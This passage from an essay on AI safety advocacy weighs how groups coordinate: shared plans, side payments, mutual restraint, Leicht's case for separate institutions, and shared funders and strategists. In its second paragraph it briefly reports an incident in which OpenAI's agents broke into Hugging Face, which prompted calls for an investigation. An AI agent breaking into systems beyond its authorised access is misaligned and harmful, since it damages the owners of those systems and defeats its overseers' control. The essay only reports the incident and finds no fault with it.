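The easiest arrangement is for groups to tell one another their plans. If protesters know that a committee votes on a bill on Tuesday, they can march on Wednesday. Sharing plans prevents harm that nobody intended, but it doesn't help if the protesters think the bill is worthless and would be glad to see it fail.

Groups can also coordinate openly while speaking to different audiences. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a coalition led by the heads of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the White House for an independent investigation (MeriTalk, *AI Policy Groups Urge White House Investigation Into OpenAI Security Incident*). A more progressive coalition asked Congress to investigate (FedScoop, *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*). The Alliance for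 Secure AI and the consumer group Public Citizen joined both efforts. Since both letters were public, nobody could embarrass these groups by revealing that they had joined both.

Dividing the work by task reduces overlap but does little about interference. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving lists gaps it would like new organisations to fill, such as policy work in neglected countries and tools to keep AI models secure. A list like this means fewer groups do the same job. But a protest and an expert briefing are already different jobs, and they can still undermine each other when both target the same senator. To reduce interference, groups have to divide up audiences or dates.

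A group harmed by another's tactics could also pay it to stop. Suppose harsher tactics add 5 points to a protest group's chance of success and take 10 from a laboratory partnership's, and each side values each point of its own chance at $10,000. Both would be better off if the partnership paid the protesters between $50,000 and $100,000 to give up those tactics. But such payments reward threats, because another group could announce a blockade just to be paid to call it off. The payment would also create a financial tie to the protesters that the partnership would especially want to keep secret.

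Mutual restraint avoids the payment, because each group gives up whatever hurts the other most. This reduces the interference, but the agreement fails if someone outside it can do the same damage. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a project to cool the planet, when one of them will go ahead whatever the result. They see reasons to exclude that nation from the vote, but exclusion would not stop it from going ahead. A funder can enforce restraint by making it a condition of a grant, for instance by requiring notice before a blockade. That works only on groups that need the money, and it makes the funder look more responsible for whatever those groups do next.

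### Leicht's case for separate institutions

Another approach is to accept that groups will make mistakes and try to stop the damage from spreading. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025), Leicht argued that AI safety organisations looked so alike that each one's political risks fell on all of them. A few funders had built the field, and new organisations had copied successful old ones. Some organisations staked a great deal on SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. When that backfired, he writes, most of the others suffered too.

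Many of these organisations also did several incompatible jobs. They spoke for scientific experts, researched policy, lobbied officials and campaigned in public. Leicht wanted separate bodies for these jobs, because a scientist seems less neutral when the same organisation is attacking a senator. He also wanted some groups to be openly conservative and others to ally with trade unions, so that each could take risks without exposing the rest. The groups should air their real disagreements in public, even if doing so hurts them.

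Suppose ten organisations each have a 10% chance of a scandal in a given year. If officials blame all of them for any scandal, each has a 65% chance of being tarnished. If officials can tell them apart, each has only its own 10% chance. But if funders create ten more organisations to add variety and officials still see a single movement, each organisation's chance of being tarnished rises to 88%. Adding organisations can therefore do more harm than having fewer if officials don't see them as separate.

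Leicht returned to the subject in *The Flood* in 2026, when employees of AI companies were about to become rich enough to fund politics on a large scale. It describes a draft bill that would have written the most ambitious state rules for advanced AI into federal law in exchange for overriding many other state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against a sponsor of the bill, Representative Lori Trahan. Leicht thought the bill would probably have failed anyway, but he worried that other politicians might now avoid proposing compromises of their own, and that no established safety group was in a position to support them. He wanted several well-funded groups making "uncorrelated bets".

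He takes seriously the case for a single strategy, which is that one well-funded organisation can concentrate on the most important target and its donors know what they are funding. He also accepts that experienced political operatives will not let funders dictate their tactics. That independence is a bigger problem than he allows, because every additional group acting on its own judgement raises the risk of the unilateralist's curse. Keeping institutions separate limits the damage one group's mistake does to the others, but it probably also makes mistakes more common.

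### When the money and staff are shared

Leicht called funding the "elephant in the room", and Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) makes a similar point from the funder's side. A conservative policy group benefits from donors known to be conservative, and many of the best grantees want less than half their money from any one source. Coefficient Giving therefore usually advises donors on their own gifts instead of pooling the money. Separate donors make a group less dependent on any one of them, but if they all follow the same advice, the group's critics will say that little has changed.

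Critics already treat formally separate groups as connected. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) covers effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and time. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called organisations tied to the movement part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", while people at one of its conferences rejected the idea that they all think alike. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account, links formally independent groups through their donors and their leaders' previous jobs. Such links do not prove that anyone coordinated the groups' decisions, but an official who already distrusts the groups may assume coordination without proof.

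Some groups are only partly separate because they share funders or strategists. Public First, the network that supported pro-regulation candidates in the midterms, has a nonpartisan super PAC, a Democratic one and a Republican one. Each can address its own side, but the same non-profit funds all three. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that at least $5.5 million of this money came from donors the non-profit had not named. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* made a similar complaint about Irreplaceable, a protest campaign that names no donors and shares a strategist with the Center for AI Safety.

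One can test an arrangement by asking what a sceptical senator would think after learning who funds and staffs each group. A conservative group with its own donors and leaders and a record of opposing other safety groups' bills would still look distinct, so the separation reduces interference. If the senator would feel deceived, the separation only hides the connection, and the harm comes when someone reveals it.

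A commenter on Leicht's essay thought it was practical to hide such a connection. A small organisation could present itself as highly conservative while its staff kept in touch with allies on the other side, and the movement would avoid damaging infighting. Leicht had warned against pretence in the essay, saying that it rarely works and people rarely believe it. Suppose an open connection to protesters would lower a partnership's chance of success by 5 points, and a secret one would lower it by 20 points if exposed. Secrecy is then better for the partnership only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. Reporters can easily find a shared employee or a common donor, and exposure would also make officials doubt groups that had hidden nothing.

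Even complete separation between strategies helps only with the harm that spreads when one is blamed for another's actions. Three campaigns with unrelated donors still compete for the same legislators' time, and a rival government will react to a technological lead no matter who paid for it. To reduce these other harms, someone has to hold back a bill or build a smaller lead.
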